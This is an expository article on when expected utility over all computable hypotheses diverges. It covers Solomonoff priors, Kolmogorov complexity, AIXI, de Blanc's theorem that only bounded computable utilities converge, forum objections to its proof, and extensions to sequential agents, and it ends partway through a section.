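# Expected utility over all programs: when it diverges and when it can be computed

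## What does it mean to average utility over all programs?

Expected utility is the standard way to score a choice whose outcome is uncertain. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how much the agent values it) by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the largest total. A bet on dice has a short, undisputed list of outcomes, but an agent that knows nothing yet about its world must first decide which worlds are possible and how likely each one is.

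In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general answer. He treated every world that a computer program could generate as possible, and gave more probability to worlds with shorter programs. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that this follows both Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Occam's preference for simple ones. But expected utility then becomes a sum with infinitely many terms, which may not converge to any value.

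### Programs as hypotheses

The simplest version of the problem appears in de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The agent picks a natural number, the world returns a natural number, and the agent's utility depends on the number returned. A hypothesis is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and a program states the rule exactly. For example, one program doubles its input and another always prints 7. After a few trials, the agent can discard every program that gets any of them wrong, but infinitely many programs will remain.

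Some programs never produce an output. For example, a program could ignore its input, search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and print the first one it finds. Mathematicians believe no such number exists, in which case the program runs forever. A program that produces an output on every input computes a total function, while one that may run forever on some inputs computes a partial function.

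No program can list all the total programs and only those, so we can't compute a list that excludes the programs with gaps in advance. Suppose a program could, and call the programs on its list $p_0, p_1, p_2$ and so on. Let D be a program that, on input n, generates the list up to $p_n$, runs $p_n$ on n, and adds 1 to the result. Every program on the list answers on every input, so D does too. D must therefore be on the list, say as $p_m$. But then on input m, D outputs both $p_m(m)$ and $p_m(m) + 1$, which is a contradiction. Any list that a program can make therefore either omits some total programs or includes some with gaps.

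There are two ways to handle this. De Blanc assigns a positive probability to every total computable function that fits the data, and does not require those probabilities to be computable. Most of the work on agents keeps the programs that fail to give an output for some inputs, and accepts probabilities that sum to less than one.

### Weights that add up to at most 1

Solomonoff gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If every string of bits were a program, the weights would sum to infinity and could not be probabilities. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, each with weight $2^{-n}$, so the strings of each length would add 1 to the total.

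The remedy is a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which no string is the beginning of another. For example, {0, 10, 110, 111} is prefix-free, but {0, 01} is not, because 0 is the beginning of 01. In a prefix-free language, the machine can detect where a program ends from the program itself.

Each infinite run of coin flips gives the binary digits of a point between 0 and 1. The runs that begin with a given program of $\ell$ bits fill an interval of width $2^{-\ell}$, which is the program's weight. For the program 10, the interval is from 1/2 to 3/4. Two of these intervals could overlap only if one program began with the other, and the code rules that out. Since the intervals all lie between 0 and 1 without overlapping, the weights sum to at most 1.

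The weight of a hypothesis is the sum of the weights of all the programs that express it, and the shortest usually contributes a large share. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of that length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A universal prior is a weighting that gives every computable hypothesis positive probability, typically about 2 to the minus its complexity. Switching programming languages changes each weight by at most a constant factor, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length.

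No program can compute K. If one could, a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because any program that prints that string must be more than a billion bits long.

### Missing probability, and grades of computability

To predict sequences, theorists use a version of the prior written M. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine (one that can run any program) produces output beginning with x when it is fed fair coin flips as its program. A program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over the programs whose output begins with x.

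Some of these random programs print a few symbols and then get stuck, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that allows for this. It gives the empty string at most 1, and it gives each string at least the total it gives to that string's one-symbol extensions. Suppose a device prints a 0 half the time, a 1 a quarter of the time, and otherwise nothing. Its semimeasure gives 1/2 to the string 0 and 1/4 to the string 1, and it doesn't assign the remaining 1/4 to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that when an agent interacts with a world, there is missing probability because the interaction may end at some finite time.

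No program can list the total computable functions. But because semimeasures are allowed to have missing probability, a program can list every semimeasure that a machine generates from coin flips just by listing the machines, as Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

M itself is still not computable, and here it helps to have more than one grade of failure.

A function is computable if a program can calculate its value to any desired precision. For example, a program can calculate π to any number of digits.

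A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate its value from below, without necessarily bounding the remaining error. One example is the halting probability, the total weight of all programs that eventually stop. To approximate it, we run the first program for one step, then the first two for another step, then the first three, and so on, adding $2^{-\ell}$ when a program of length $\ell$ stops. The estimate never falls, but we can't tell how close it is, because a program that has run for a billion steps may stop on the next one or never. M(x) is lower semicomputable for the same reason. K(x) is upper semicomputable, meaning that it can be approximated from above, because the length of the shortest program found so far that prints x never rises.

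A function is limit computable if a program can make a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. The guesses can rise or fall along the way, and there need not be a bound on how long they take to get close. A natural example is the probability that a 1 follows x, which is M(x1) divided by M(x). The estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both increase, but at different rates, so their ratio can go up and down before it settles. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point for a preliminary answer. If a function isn't limit computable, no ordinary program can make guesses that converge to its values. Logicians classify such functions using the arithmetical hierarchy.

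### Agents and environments

An agent that acts more than once takes an action at each step and receives a percept, which in most of this literature consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For a robot, the actions drive the motors, the observations come from its cameras, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action.

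AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It weights every lower semicomputable environment by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected total discounted reward. Leike and Hutter assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, which keeps this total finite, but AIXI is still uncomputable.

### The sum, and how it can fail

In de Blanc's one-step setting, the expected utility of the input k is

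$$EU(k) = \sum_{f} p(f)\, U(f(k)),$$

where f runs over the hypotheses, p(f) is the probability of f, and U is the utility of the number that f returns. For an agent that acts over time, a policy takes the place of k and the resulting history takes the place of f(k). The expected score of a policy, given the history so far, is its value function.

An infinite sum, or series, converges if its running totals approach a finite number as one adds more terms. Expected utility must also not depend on the order of the terms, because the hypotheses have no privileged order. We therefore add the positive terms and the negative terms separately. If both totals are finite, the series has the same finite sum in every order. If only the positive total is infinite, the expected utility is plus infinity, and if only the negative total is infinite, it is minus infinity. If both are infinite, the expected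 utility is undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

Expected utility over a finite list of programs is always finite, as long as each program's utility is finite. For example, an agent might consider four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The first prints 3, the second prints 10, the third prints 100, and the fourth runs forever without printing anything. Utility is the number printed. If the agent assigns the fourth program a utility of zero, the expected utility is 1.5 + 2.5 + 12.5 = 16.5. (If it instead excludes that program and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the expected utility is about 18.9.) Program 110 has a weight of only 1/8 but contributes about three quarters of the total. If it printed a billion instead of 100, the total would be about 125 million, which is still finite.

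Now suppose the code continues forever with programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, so the n-th program has n bits and weight $2^{-n}$. Whether the average converges depends on how fast the printed numbers grow.

| The n-th program prints | Its term in the sum | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | $n/2^n$ | 2 |
| $n^2$ | $n^2/2^n$ | 6 |
| $2^n$ | 1 | infinite |
| $2^n/n$ for odd n, $-2^n/n$ for even n | $1/n$ or $-1/n$ | undefined |

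The case of $2^n$ is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the modern version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n$ units of utility if that takes n flips. Half the time the player wins 2 units, and three quarters of the time no more than 4. Every prize is finite, but the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which diverges. Each extra flip halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible number of flips adds 1 to the sum. With a limit of ten flips, the expected utility is 10 units, and with a limit of a thousand, it is 1,000.

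The last row is the Pasadena game, a variant that Nover and Hájek published in 2004. In the order of the flips, its terms are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, and the running total approaches about 0.69. If each positive term is followed by two negative ones, the same terms add up to half of that. Other orders can give any total.

The St. Petersburg paradox doesn't require certainty that the bank will pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hájek and Smithson's observation that the paradox is contagious, because an agent that gives any positive probability to the offer being genuine faces an infinite expectation. An agent with a universal prior can't give that hypothesis zero probability, since a short program can simulate the coin and the payout rule.

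Ordinary programming languages can also express much larger numbers in short programs than the doubling code can. The expression 9^9 (nine to the ninth power) has nine digits when written out. Adding two characters to make 9^9^9 gives a number with more than 369 million digits. At eight bits a character, the longer expression has 16 more bits, so its weight falls by a factor of 65,536, which is far less than the factor by which the number grows. If the utility is bounded, the average cannot diverge, because the weights add up to at most 1 and the average therefore cannot exceed the bound. De Blanc proved in 2007 that among computable utilities, only the bounded ones avoid divergence.

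An agent of this kind may have no average utility, and even if the average exists, there may be no program that can compute it. For example, if an agent values a program at 1 if it stops and at 0 if it does not, its expected utility is the halting probability described above, a definite number between 0 and 1. Someone who knew the first n binary digits of that number could add up the weights of programs as they stop until the total reached those digits. No other program of n bits or fewer could then ever stop, because its weight would push the total too high. A program that could compute as many digits as needed could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

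## Why does an unbounded utility have no finite average?

Changing 9^9 to 9^9^9 in a program adds only 16 bits. When a program's weight depends on its length, jumps like this can make the average of an unbounded utility diverge.

### Short programs that print enormous numbers

Take a program that starts with 2, squares it m times, and prints the result, $2^{2^m}$. Its text is the same for every m except for m itself, which has about log m binary digits (logarithms here are base 2). The machine must also be able to detect where m ends. One way is to write every digit twice and finish with the pair 01, so that 6, which is 110 in binary, becomes 11110001. The whole program then takes about c + 2 log m bits, where c is a constant, so its weight is about $2^{-c}/m^2$.

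Suppose that c is 100 and that the agent's utility equals the number printed.

| m | Number printed | Weight of the program | Term in the expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $2^{64}$ | about $2^{-105.2}$ | about $2^{-41}$ |
| 7 | $2^{128}$ | about $2^{-105.6}$ | about $2^{22}$ |
| 8 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{-106}$ | $2^{150}$ |

The term for m = 6 is less than a trillionth. The next is about five million, and the one after that has 46 digits. Raising m by one hardly changes the weight but squares the prize, so the terms keep growing and the sum is infinite. (Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward, relies on the same imbalance.)

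A utility that grows slowly still has no finite average, as long as a program can calculate it and it has no upper limit. We replace the program with one that searches 0, 1, 2 and so on for the first number with a utility of at least $2^{2^m}$, and prints that number. The search instructions add a fixed number of bits to c.

Evidence doesn't make the average finite either. A program can use a table to reproduce every result the agent has seen so far, and return the enormous number on every other input. The table makes c larger, but c is still a constant. If c rises from 100 to 1,100, the terms stay tiny up to m = 10, but the term for m = 11 is about $2^{941}$.

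### Why this is not yet a proof for every prior

The calculation above assumes that a program's weight depends on its length in the usual way, but an agent might use a prior that gives long programs much less weight. For example, number all programs in order of length and give program n the weight $2^{-2^n}$. These weights are positive and add up to less than 1. A program of $\ell$ bits has a number of roughly $2^{\ell}$, so the program that prints $2^{2^m}$ has a number of roughly $2^{100} m^2$. Its weight is so small that its term is practically zero for every m, so the informal argument no longer shows that the average diverges.

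We could respond with larger numbers. A program of about the same length can print a tower of m twos (2, then $2^2$, then $2^{2^2}$, and so on), and from m = 7 onwards the tower outweighs even this penalty. But the agent could then choose a prior that falls faster than the towers grow, and we would need larger numbers again. No list of numbers fixed in advance can make the average diverge for every prior, so the numbers have to depend on the prior.

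De Blanc solved this problem with a function that grows faster than any penalty a program can compute.

### The assumptions of the theorem

As in the one-step choice described earlier, the agent picks a natural number and the world returns one. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) covers repeated interactions instead. Let h be the true function that describes the world. The agent has tested a finite set I of inputs, so it knows h(i) for every i in I.

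Let $\varphi_0, \varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ be the functions computed by all programs in numerical order, including the partial ones. Let $S_I$ be the set of total computable functions that agree with h on every tested input. The agent's hypotheses must include every function in $S_I$ and may include others, even uncomputable ones.

The assumption about the prior is that some computable function $\bar p$ returns a rational number for every program number n, with

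$$0 < \bar p(n) \le p(\varphi_n) \quad \text{whenever } \varphi_n \text{ is in } S_I.$$

The probability p need not be computable, as long as it has a positive, computable lower bound $\bar p$. A universal prior has such a bound because it gives each hypothesis at least the weight of any one of its programs. We can therefore let $\bar p(n) = 2^{-\ell(n)}$, where $\ell(n)$ is the length of program n, which we can compute without running the program. When the agent discards refuted hypotheses and rescales the rest to add up to 1, the remaining probabilities only rise, so the bound still holds for them.

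We assume that some unbounded computable function $\bar U$, again with rational values, satisfies $|\bar U(y)| \le |U(y)|$ for every output y. A program can then search for an output whose utility is guaranteed to be as large in absolute value as we like, though it may be positive or negative.

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, the series for the expected utility EU(k) diverges for every input k that the agent has not yet tested.

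### A function that outgrows every computable function

For an untested input k, De Blanc defines B(x) as the largest number that any of programs 0 to x returns on k, ignoring programs that never return anything. Here is an invented example with k = 5.

| Program n | Its output on input 5 | B(n) | Program that attains B(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | none, it runs forever | 3 | 0 |
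| 2 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 4 |

To fill in the third column, we have to know that program 1 never returns anything, and there is no general method for finding that out.

B is a relative of the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Radó asked how many 1s a simple computer called a Turing machine can leave on its tape before it halts, if it has n internal states and the tape starts blank. The answers for one to five states are 1, 4, 6, 13 and 4,098, and the answer for six is unknown. Radó proved that this function eventually exceeds every computable function, but de Blanc needs only a weaker fact about B.

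**Lemma.** If f is a total computable function, then B(x) > f(x) for infinitely many x.

The proof uses the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The theorem lets us write a program that uses its own number in its calculations. More exactly, for every computable rule Q(i, x), there is a program number e such that program e returns Q(e, x) on every input x.

Inserting a program's number into its text changes the text and therefore the number, so the construction uses programs that take two inputs. For each i, let s(i) be the number of the one-input program that, on input x, runs the two-input program i on the pair (i, x). We can find s(i) by editing text, without running anything. Let a be the number of a two-input program that, on the pair (i, x), first calculates s(i) and then returns Q(s(i), x), and let e = s(a). On input x, program e runs program a on the pair (a, x),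 which returns Q(s(a), x) = Q(e, x).

To prove the lemma, suppose B(x) > f(x) for only finitely many x. Then we can add a large enough constant to f to get a function F with F(x) > B(x) for every x. F is also computable. By the recursion theorem, with Q(i, x) = F(i), there is a program e that returns F(e) on every input, including k. But B(e) is the largest output on k among the programs 0 to e, so B(e) is at least F(e). This contradicts F(e) > B(e).

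### Infinitely many terms of size at least 1

The next step is to turn the large outputs that define B into hypotheses that fit the data. For each program number n, let G(n) be the number of a program that does the following:

- On a tested input, it returns the known result from a table.
- On any other input, it runs program n on k, waits for the output, and then returns the first y for which $|\bar U(y)|$ is at least that output.

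If program n returns a number on k, the search ends, because $\bar U$ is unbounded. Program G(n) then computes a total function that agrees with all the data, so it belongs to $S_I$. We can compute G(n) from n even if program n never finishes, because we only need to write out the text of the new program.

De Blanc then bounds how small the probabilities of these hypotheses can be. Assume for now that $\bar p(G(y))$ is positive for every y, and let q(x) be the largest of the numbers $1/\bar p(G(y))$ for y from 0 to x, rounded up to a whole number. Then q is computable and never decreases, so by the lemma B(j) > q(j) for infinitely many j.

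For each of these j, let $u_j$ be a program number no greater than j whose output on k is B(j), as in the last column of the example. Let $f_j$ be the function that program $G(u_j)$ computes. Then

$$|U(f_j(k))| \ge |\bar U(f_j(k))| \ge B(j) \ge q(j) \ge q(u_j) \ge \frac{1}{\bar p(G(u_j))} \ge \frac{1}{p(f_j)}.$$

The first inequality is the assumption about the utility, and the second comes from the construction of G. The third is the lemma. The fourth holds because q never decreases and $u_j \le j$, the fifth is the definition of q, and the last is the assumption about the prior. Multiplying both ends by $p(f_j)$ gives

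$$p(f_j)\,|U(f_j(k))| \ge 1.$$

De Blanc concludes that infinitely many terms of the series have a size of at least 1. The same program can attain B(j) for many values of j, so the terms for different j may not all be distinct, but infinitely many of them are. $|U(f_j(k))|$ is at least B(j), which grows without limit, and each hypothesis has only one finite utility on input k, so no finite set of hypotheses could supply all the functions $f_j$.

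A series with infinitely many terms of absolute value 1 or more can't converge, even if some terms are positive and others negative. If the running total approached a limit, the terms would have to shrink to zero. For example, the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

### A shorter proof

The recursion theorem also gives a direct proof that doesn't use B. The proof constructs a hypothesis that calculates its own penalty and then yields a utility large enough to outweigh it.

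For each positive whole number n, the recursion theorem gives a program with some number e that works as follows:

1. On a tested input, return the known result.
2. On any other input, calculate $\bar p(e)$. If it is zero or negative, return 0.
3. If it is positive, return the first y for which $|\bar U(y)|$ is at least $n/\bar p(e)$.

This program always finishes. The function $\bar p$ returns a rational value for every program number, so the program can decide whether that value is positive. The search in step 3 ends because $\bar U$ is unbounded. So program e computes a total function that agrees with the data, and this function is in $S_I$. By assumption, $\bar p(e)$ is then positive, so the program never returns 0 under step 2. We include that instruction only to avoid a circular argument, in which we would need $\bar p(e)$ to be positive to show that the program is total, and need the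 program to be total to show that $\bar p(e)$ is positive.

On the untested input k, the hypothesis therefore contributes a term of size

$$p(\varphi_e)\,|U(\varphi_e(k))| \ge \bar p(e) \times \frac{n}{\bar p(e)} = n.$$

This works for every n, so the series contains terms of arbitrarily large size. Each hypothesis contributes only one finite term, so these terms must come from infinitely many hypotheses.

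With the earlier prior $2^{-2^e}$, the program searches for a prize worth at least $n \times 2^{2^e}$. If the prior falls faster, the program calculates a smaller $\bar p(e)$ and searches for a larger prize, so no computable prior falls fast enough to make the average finite.

Suppose that U is computable and unbounded above. Then step 3 of the short proof can search for outputs with large positive utilities, and the positive terms add up to infinity. If U is also bounded below, the negative terms have a finite total, so the expected utility of every untested input is plus infinity. A tested input has a known result with a finite utility, so the agent would rate every untested input above every tested one and would have no way to choose among the untested ones. If U is computable and unbounded in both directions, the positive and negative totals are both infinite, and the expected utility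 of every untested input is undefined.

### Do the objections to the proof stand?

Readers of the forum LessWrong found one real gap in the 2007 proof. De Blanc writes that program G(n) computes a function in $S_I$ for every n. But if program n never returns anything on k, G(n) runs forever on every untested input, so it computes a partial function, and $S_I$ contains only total functions.

The function q may not exist, because its definition divides by $\bar p(G(y))$ for every y up to x. Some of the programs G(y) compute partial functions, and the assumptions allow $\bar p$ to be zero for them. The hypotheses that produce the large terms avoid this problem, because De Blanc uses only the programs $G(u_j)$ for them, and program $u_j$ returns the number B(j) on k.

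The agent does not also have to assign positive probability to partial functions. We can define q using only those y for which $\bar p(G(y))$ is positive, and let q(x) be 1 if there are no such y up to x. The values are rational, so a program can check whether they are positive, and q is still computable. The numbers $u_j$ all pass the check because $G(u_j)$ computes a function in $S_I$, so every inequality in the chain still holds. The theorem is correct as stated, and the short proof avoids the gap.

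A more ambitious objection came from Phil Goetz (2011), in *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*. His agent has an unbounded utility, equal to the number that the world returns, but an expected utility of no more than 3. It considers the hypotheses $f_1, f_2, f_3$ and so on, where

$$f_i(k) = \left(2\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right)\right)^i,$$

which is always less than $2^i$. It gives $f_i$ the probability $3/4^i$, and these probabilities add up to 1. The i-th term of the expected utility is then less than $3 \times 2^i/4^i = 3/2^i$, so the sum is at most 3. (The functions don't always return whole numbers, as the theorem requires, but rounding down would fix that.)

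Goetz's arithmetic is right, but he can't choose which hypotheses to include, because the theorem requires the agent to give positive probability to every total computable function that fits the data. Suppose $f_4$ fits the results on the finite set of inputs the agent has tested. Another reader pointed out that one can define a function that equals $f_4$ on those inputs and behaves completely differently on all others. This function fits the data just as well but isn't on Goetz's list. Goetz accepted the objection.

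In *All of AlephNeil's Comments + Replies*, the forum user AlephNeil says the agent has to consider exactly those functions that return the known results on the tested inputs and agree with an arbitrary computable function on the rest. So a finite amount of data can make a particular output on a new input improbable, but can't rule it out.

Goetz replied that his example would work if the agent could assign zero probability to hypotheses whose only merit is that nothing has refuted them, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011. He is right, but the theorem only covers agents that consider every computable world possible, so his example isn't a counterexample.

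Goetz also worried that there might be too many functions in $S_I$ for all of them to have positive probability. There are not, because $S_I$ contains only computable functions. Each one has a program, and programs are finite strings, so there are only countably many. We can give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. This would be impossible for the set of all functions from natural numbers to natural numbers, which is uncountable, because giving each function a positive probability would make the total infinite.

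One reader in the discussion thought it easy to oversell the theorem, because it depends on a "weird constraint" on the lower bound $\bar p$. The function has to return a value for every program number, even when nobody can tell whether that program computes a total function. Another reader asked why the agent couldn't just divide the probability of each hypothesis by its utility. AlephNeil answered that calculating the utility might mean running a program that never finishes, whereas $\bar p$ must always return a value.

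We can test how much depends on this constraint. Let utility equal the number returned, and give each program n that computes a function in $S_I$ the weight

$$\frac{2^{-(n+1)}}{1 + \varphi_n(k)}.$$

Each of these programs then contributes less than $2^{-(n+1)}$ to the expected utility of k, so the sum is less than 1. To turn the weights into probabilities, we divide them by their total, which is positive, and the expected utility remains finite. Every function in $S_I$ has a positive probability, and the utility is unbounded and computable. To make the average finite for every input at once, we can divide by 1 plus the largest output of program n on inputs 0 to n. A program can calculate each weight given that program n is total, but it can't return a positive lower bound on the weight of each total program while also returning an answer for all the others.

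The theorem would be false without this constraint. The constraint is natural for the agents considered here because a universal prior is based on the lengths of programs, which we can measure without knowing what the programs do. To escape the theorem while keeping every hypothesis, an agent has to lower the probability of a world because of how much utility it offers.

### Among computable utilities, only the bounded ones converge

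The converse of the theorem is much easier to prove. A bounded utility always has a finite average because the probabilities add up to at most 1.

The theorem covers every unbounded computable utility. If the values of U are rational, U can serve as its own lower bound $\bar U$. If they are real numbers, a program can approximate $|U(y)|$ to within 1 and subtract 1, replacing any negative result with 0. This gives a rational-valued function that never exceeds $|U(y)|$ and is unbounded whenever U is. De Blanc's corollary is that, under his assumption about the prior, a computable utility has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

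For example, the utility $1 - 2^{-y}$ increases with y but never reaches 1, so its average is always finite. The utility log log (y + 2) grows so slowly that it is still below 9 when y has a hundred digits, yet its average diverges. The theorem also applies to some utilities that no program can compute exactly. One such utility equals y + 1 if program y halts on input 0, and y otherwise. It is never less than y, so its average diverges too.

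## Does the result hold for an agent that acts over time?

In de Blanc's 2007 theorem, the agent makes one choice and receives one number. Agents such as AIXI act repeatedly, and their utility may depend on everything they receive. De Blanc extended the theorem to such agents in 2009. The extended theorem still rules out a finite expected utility for a large class of unbounded utility functions, but it is harder to tell which functions belong to that class.

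Actions and percepts are natural numbers, which might encode motor commands and camera images. An environment is a function that turns the list of actions so far into the next percept. The function is deterministic, so the agent is uncertain only about which function describes its world. The assumptions about probability are the same as before, with ρ(e) as the computable lower bound on the probability of the environment that program e computes. The utility U assigns a real number to every infinite sequence of percepts.

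### What a finite beginning can guarantee

No program can read an infinite sequence to the end, so de Blanc asks only for guarantees based on finite beginnings. A utility U is computably unbounded from above if there is a program $U_L$ with two properties:

- If $U_L$ stops on a finite string of percepts s, it prints an integer no larger than the utility of any infinite sequence that begins with s.
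- For every integer m, there is a string on which $U_L$ prints a number above m.

The program may run forever on other strings. U is computably unbounded from below if −U is computably unbounded from above.

For example, suppose utility is the square of the third percept. Then $U_L$ can wait for three percepts and print the square of the third, because later percepts don't affect utility. A program only needs to approximate U from below, not calculate it exactly, so every lower semicomputable utility with no upper limit meets the condition.

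The condition has to hold for the sequences that begin with the percepts the agent has already received. For example, a utility equal to the square of the third percept meets the condition until the third percept arrives. After that, the utility is a known finite number, so its expected value is finite too.

### Environments that play a recording

For any m, the proof needs a sequence of percepts with a utility of at least m. A program could try the finite strings one after another until $U_L$ guarantees a utility of at least m. But if $U_L$ runs forever on the first string, the search never reaches the second.

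De Blanc's search lemma solves this by interleaving the calculations. For example, in round r we can run $U_L$ for r steps on each of the first r strings. Suppose that $U_L$ never stops on the first string, prints 5 for the second after three steps, and prints 40 for the third after seven. If we are searching for a utility of at least 10, we reject the second string in round 3 and return the third in round 7. The search always ends, because some string has a high enough guarantee and $U_L$ prints that guarantee after finitely many steps.

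To turn the string into an environment, we extend it to an infinite sequence by repeating an arbitrary percept forever. At step t, the environment returns the t-th entry of this sequence, regardless of the agent's actions. The sequence must start with everything the agent has seen so far, so we search only strings that are compatible with the past. If the string we find is shorter than the past, the program adds the remaining past percepts before the repeated one. Every policy then leads to the same percepts, with a utility of at least m.

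We still need an m large enough to outweigh the improbability of the recording. For this, De Blanc again uses the fast-growing function B. His definition of the penalty has the same harmless gap as in 2007. The shorter argument from the previous section also works here, with a program e that plays a recording whose utility is at least n/ρ(e).

### Why past observations do not help

More experience does not make these recordings negligible. A recording that contains the agent's whole past fits the data perfectly, so, as in the one-step case, its probability never falls when the agent discards refuted environments and rescales the rest. Suppose that the recording starts with probability $2^{-500}$ and that the agent discards environments with 99.9% of the total probability. The recording then becomes a thousand times more probable, and its term in the expected utility becomes a thousand times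 larger.

A recording of a longer past needs a longer program, which has a lower prior probability, but the search is then for a utility large enough to make up for this.

### The three outcomes

The environments that play recordings contribute infinitely many terms of at least 1, so the positive terms add up to infinity. The theorem does not assume that the utility is bounded below, so the negative terms may add up to minus infinity.

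| Utility is computably unbounded | Expected utility of every policy | Example, where x is the next percept |
|---|---|---|
| from above | undefined or plus infinity | x |
| from below | undefined or minus infinity | −x |
| from above and below | undefined | x if x is even, −x if x is odd |

The second row follows from the first by applying the theorem to −U. In the third row both results hold, so the expected utility must be undefined, the only outcome consistent with both. When the utility is x, there are no negative terms, so the expected utility is plus infinity. No policy has a finite expected utility in any of these cases, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

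Discounting doesn't prevent the divergence as long as percepts can be arbitrarily large. If the percept at step $t$ counts for only $2^{-t}$ as much, an environment can send a percept $2^t$ times as large.

### With finitely many percepts, computable utilities are bounded

A camera with a fixed number of pixels can send only finitely many different images. Theorists usually give their agents the same limit. For example, Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumes finite sets of actions and observations, and utilities between 0 and 1. When there are finitely many percepts, any utility that a program can calculate for every sequence is bounded, so the theorem does not apply to it.

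The reason is continuity. A utility U on infinite sequences is continuous if a long enough finite beginning determines its value to any precision. That is, for every sequence x and every ε > 0, there is an n such that all sequences with the same first n percepts as x have utilities within ε of U(x). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) states the condition as a requirement that the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound on utility over all continuations of the first n percepts both approach U(x) as n grows.

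Suppose the percepts are 0s and 1s, and the utility is $x_1/2 + x_2/4 + x_3/8 + \cdots$. The first ten percepts determine the utility to within 1/1024, because the rest can add at most that much.

Every computable utility is continuous. A program that calculates U(x) to within ε stops after a finite time, so it reads only the first n percepts of x. It would print the same answer for any sequence y that starts with those n percepts. Since that answer is within ε of both U(x) and U(y), the two differ by at most 2ε.

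If there are only k possible percepts, a continuous utility on all infinite sequences must be bounded. Suppose it is unbounded, and call a finite string bad if the utility is unbounded on the sequences that begin with it. The empty string is then bad. If a string is bad, at least one of its k one-percept extensions is bad too, because otherwise each extension would have a bound, and the largest of those k bounds would cover the original string. So we can start from the empty string and keep moving to a bad extension forever, which gives an infinite sequence x whose finite beginnings are all bad. But by continuity, x has a finite beginning such that every sequence starting with it has utility within 1 of x's utility. That beginning is not bad, which is a contradiction.

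This is an instance of the mathematical property called compactness. In *Decisions over Sequences*, Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2022) use a similar argument about a decision maker who sees an endless sequence of alternatives from a finite set. If she always decides after seeing finitely many alternatives, whatever the sequence, then the same finite number is enough for every sequence.

The same holds for a program that calculates utilities. If it approximates U to within 1 on every sequence of bits, it never reads past some fixed number of bits. If that number is 10, the program can give at most 1,024 different answers, so U can't exceed the largest of them by more than 1. In *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), Martín Escardó wrote short programs that find such a number for functions with whole-number values.

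The proof breaks down if there are infinitely many percepts. Let utility be the first percept, which can be any natural number. This utility is computable and continuous. Each extension of the empty string fixes the utility at a finite number, so none of the extensions are bad. But the empty string is bad, because there are infinitely many of these numbers and no largest one.

### The time of the first 1

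An agent that receives only one bit at a time can still learn about arbitrarily large numbers, since the environment can spread a number over many steps. The simplest way is to encode the number as the step at which the first 1 arrives. Suppose utility equals this number, or 0 if a 1 never arrives.

Every sequence has a finite utility, but no program can compute it for all of them. After a million 0s, the utility could still be 0 or any whole number above a million, and seeing more 0s never determines which. So the utility is discontinuous at the sequence of all 0s, though it is continuous at every other sequence. Giving the all-zero sequence a different value wouldn't make the utility continuous there, because sequences that agree with it for longer and longer have utilities that grow without limit. The bad strings in the compactness proof are the strings of 0s, and extending them forever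 gives the all-zero sequence.

The theorem applies to this utility. $U_L$ reads until it finds a 1 and prints the position of that 1, and it runs forever on a string of 0s. Since the utility is never negative, every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity as long as the agent has seen only 0s. Once the agent sees a 1, the utility is fixed, so the expected utility is finite.

A bounded utility has a finite expected value even if it jumps. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, by Abram Demski, gives the example of an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. This utility jumps by 20 at the sequence in which the agent puts off pressing the button forever, so no program can compute it, but its expected value still lies between −10 and 10. Demski thinks that preferences like this may be legitimate, and he counts their exclusion against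 the requirement that utilities be computable. He mentions the St. Petersburg game as another case that the requirement excludes. The game resembles the time of the first 1, because the prize depends on when the first head appears and an endless run of tails has no natural prize.

### A utility computable in every computable world

The compactness proof requires the utility to be continuous on all infinite sequences, including those that no program can generate. A computable policy in a computable environment produces only computable sequences of percepts, so continuity on the other sequences may seem irrelevant to an agent's designer.

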